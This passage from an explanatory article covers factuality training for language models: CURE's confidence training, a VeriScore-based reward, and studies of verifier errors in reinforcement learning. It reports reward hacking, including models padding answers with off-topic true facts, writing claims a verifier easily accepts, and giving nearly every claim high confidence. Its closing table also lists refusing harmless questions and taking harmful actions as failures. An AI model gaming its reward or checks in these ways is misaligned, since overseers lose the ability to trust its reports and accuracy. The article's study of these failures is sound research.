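Liu and Wang tested CURE on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They compared its accuracy with that of an earlier method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which rewards a model for accurate claims but doesn't train its confidence. They also used AUROC to compare CURE's confidence scores with estimates from the original Llama model.

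| Test | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The improvement in accuracy is large. Liu and Wang report a relative gain of 39.9% for biographies, or 18.8 percentage points, but about a third of the claims in those biographies were still wrong.

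The confidence scores are much less useful. Their AUROC of 0.67 means a false claim scores higher than a true one about a third of the time. On biographies, the scores were no better than the original model's at separating true claims from false ones, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. A harness could use the scores to help decide which claims to look up first, but they are too weak to replace the search.

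VeriScore was also used both to train the model and to grade it. On DeepFact-Bench, which has harder claims taken from research reports, VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims. Some of CURE's gain may therefore come from learning to write claims that VeriScore can easily confirm.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and good confidence scores together. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so giving every claim a high score earned nearly the full reward. About 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. A more accurate model may therefore not be better at signalling doubt.

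### Training on the verifier's verdicts

CURE already combines the two approaches, because it uses a verifier's verdicts to train the model. In the method that Chen and colleagues developed at Meta, VeriScore checks each answer during training, and the model learns to write answers that score well. After training, the model can write without having each answer checked.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel.

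The reward needed three parts to stop the model from gaming it. If an answer has *T* claims and VeriScore supports *F* of them, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*,

where *B* is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if it doesn't, and λ and μ set the weight of the second and third parts.

The first part rewards accuracy. On its own, it encourages short answers, because stating one true fact is easier than stating 50 without a mistake. The second part rewards detail, but a model can game it by adding true facts that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third part lowers the reward for such an answer.

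On average across six tests, the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original's, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. A judging model rated its answers at least as helpful overall. Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore for these tests and their faster version for training, but the two versions work similarly, so a model that learned to exploit one would probably also score well on the other.

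The basic difficulty is that training rewards the model for having its answers accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that if the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, training does not distinguish a correct answer from an error that the verifier accepts.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to satisfy lists of requirements for medical and scientific answers, with another model as the verifier. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the requirements that the verifier had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, all three rejected 39% of these judgements in medicine at the start of training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The verifier's scores kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off.

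With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for things an answer merely implied, and accepted statements on the right topic that didn't make the required point. A fact-checking verifier can make the same mistakes when it compares a claim with a passage.

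A better verifier didn't solve the whole problem. In medicine, judges using the lists preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but the same judges without the lists preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less relevant, and their factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the weight in the lists was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the lists caused the decline.

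Not every verifier error does this much harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that some experiments found that training tolerates error rates of up to 20%, while others found that it amplifies small faults. In the paper's own experiments, two fixes that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, so the total number of errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. An error is more dangerous if a model can exploit it on many questions. For example, if a verifier accepted any claim that began with "some evidence suggests", the model could learn to begin every doubtful claim that way.

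A builder who trains a model on one verifier's verdicts should use a different verifier, with a separate search service, in the harness. The original verifier would find few errors because the model has learned to write what that verifier accepts. People also need to review a sample of accepted claims, since a rising acceptance rate could mean either that the model is more accurate or that it has learned to exploit the verifier.

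### Who should deal with which failure

People still have to decide what to do with an answer, and many have relied on wrong ones. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The figure shows that AI errors reach important decisions, though it doesn't measure how often AI is wrong.

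In the table below, "both" means that neither training nor outside software is likely to be enough alone.

| Failure | Who should deal with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Model | Training rewards the habit, and warnings in a prompt may not stop it. |
| Stating a fact that has changed since training | Harness | The new fact isn't in the weights, but a search can find it. |
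| Inventing a citation or misquoting a source | Harness | Code or a search can compare the text with the source. |
| Repeating a common falsehood with confidence | Harness | The model's own confidence gives no warning. |
| Writing false claims that a verifier accepts | Both | Training needs a better reward, and the harness needs a different verifier. |
| Refusing harmless questions or answering dangerous ones | Both | The model has to understand the request, and the harness can apply local rules. |
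| Taking a harmful action | Both | Training can make the attempt less likely, and limits on permissions can block it. |
| Leaving out something important | Both | The model has to judge what readers need, and the harness can check for required items such as side effects. |
| Selecting evidence to favour one side | People, with help from both | A search can find the missing studies, but someone who knows the subject has to judge the balance. |
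| Accepting too much risk in a serious decision | People | Someone has to answer for the consequences. |
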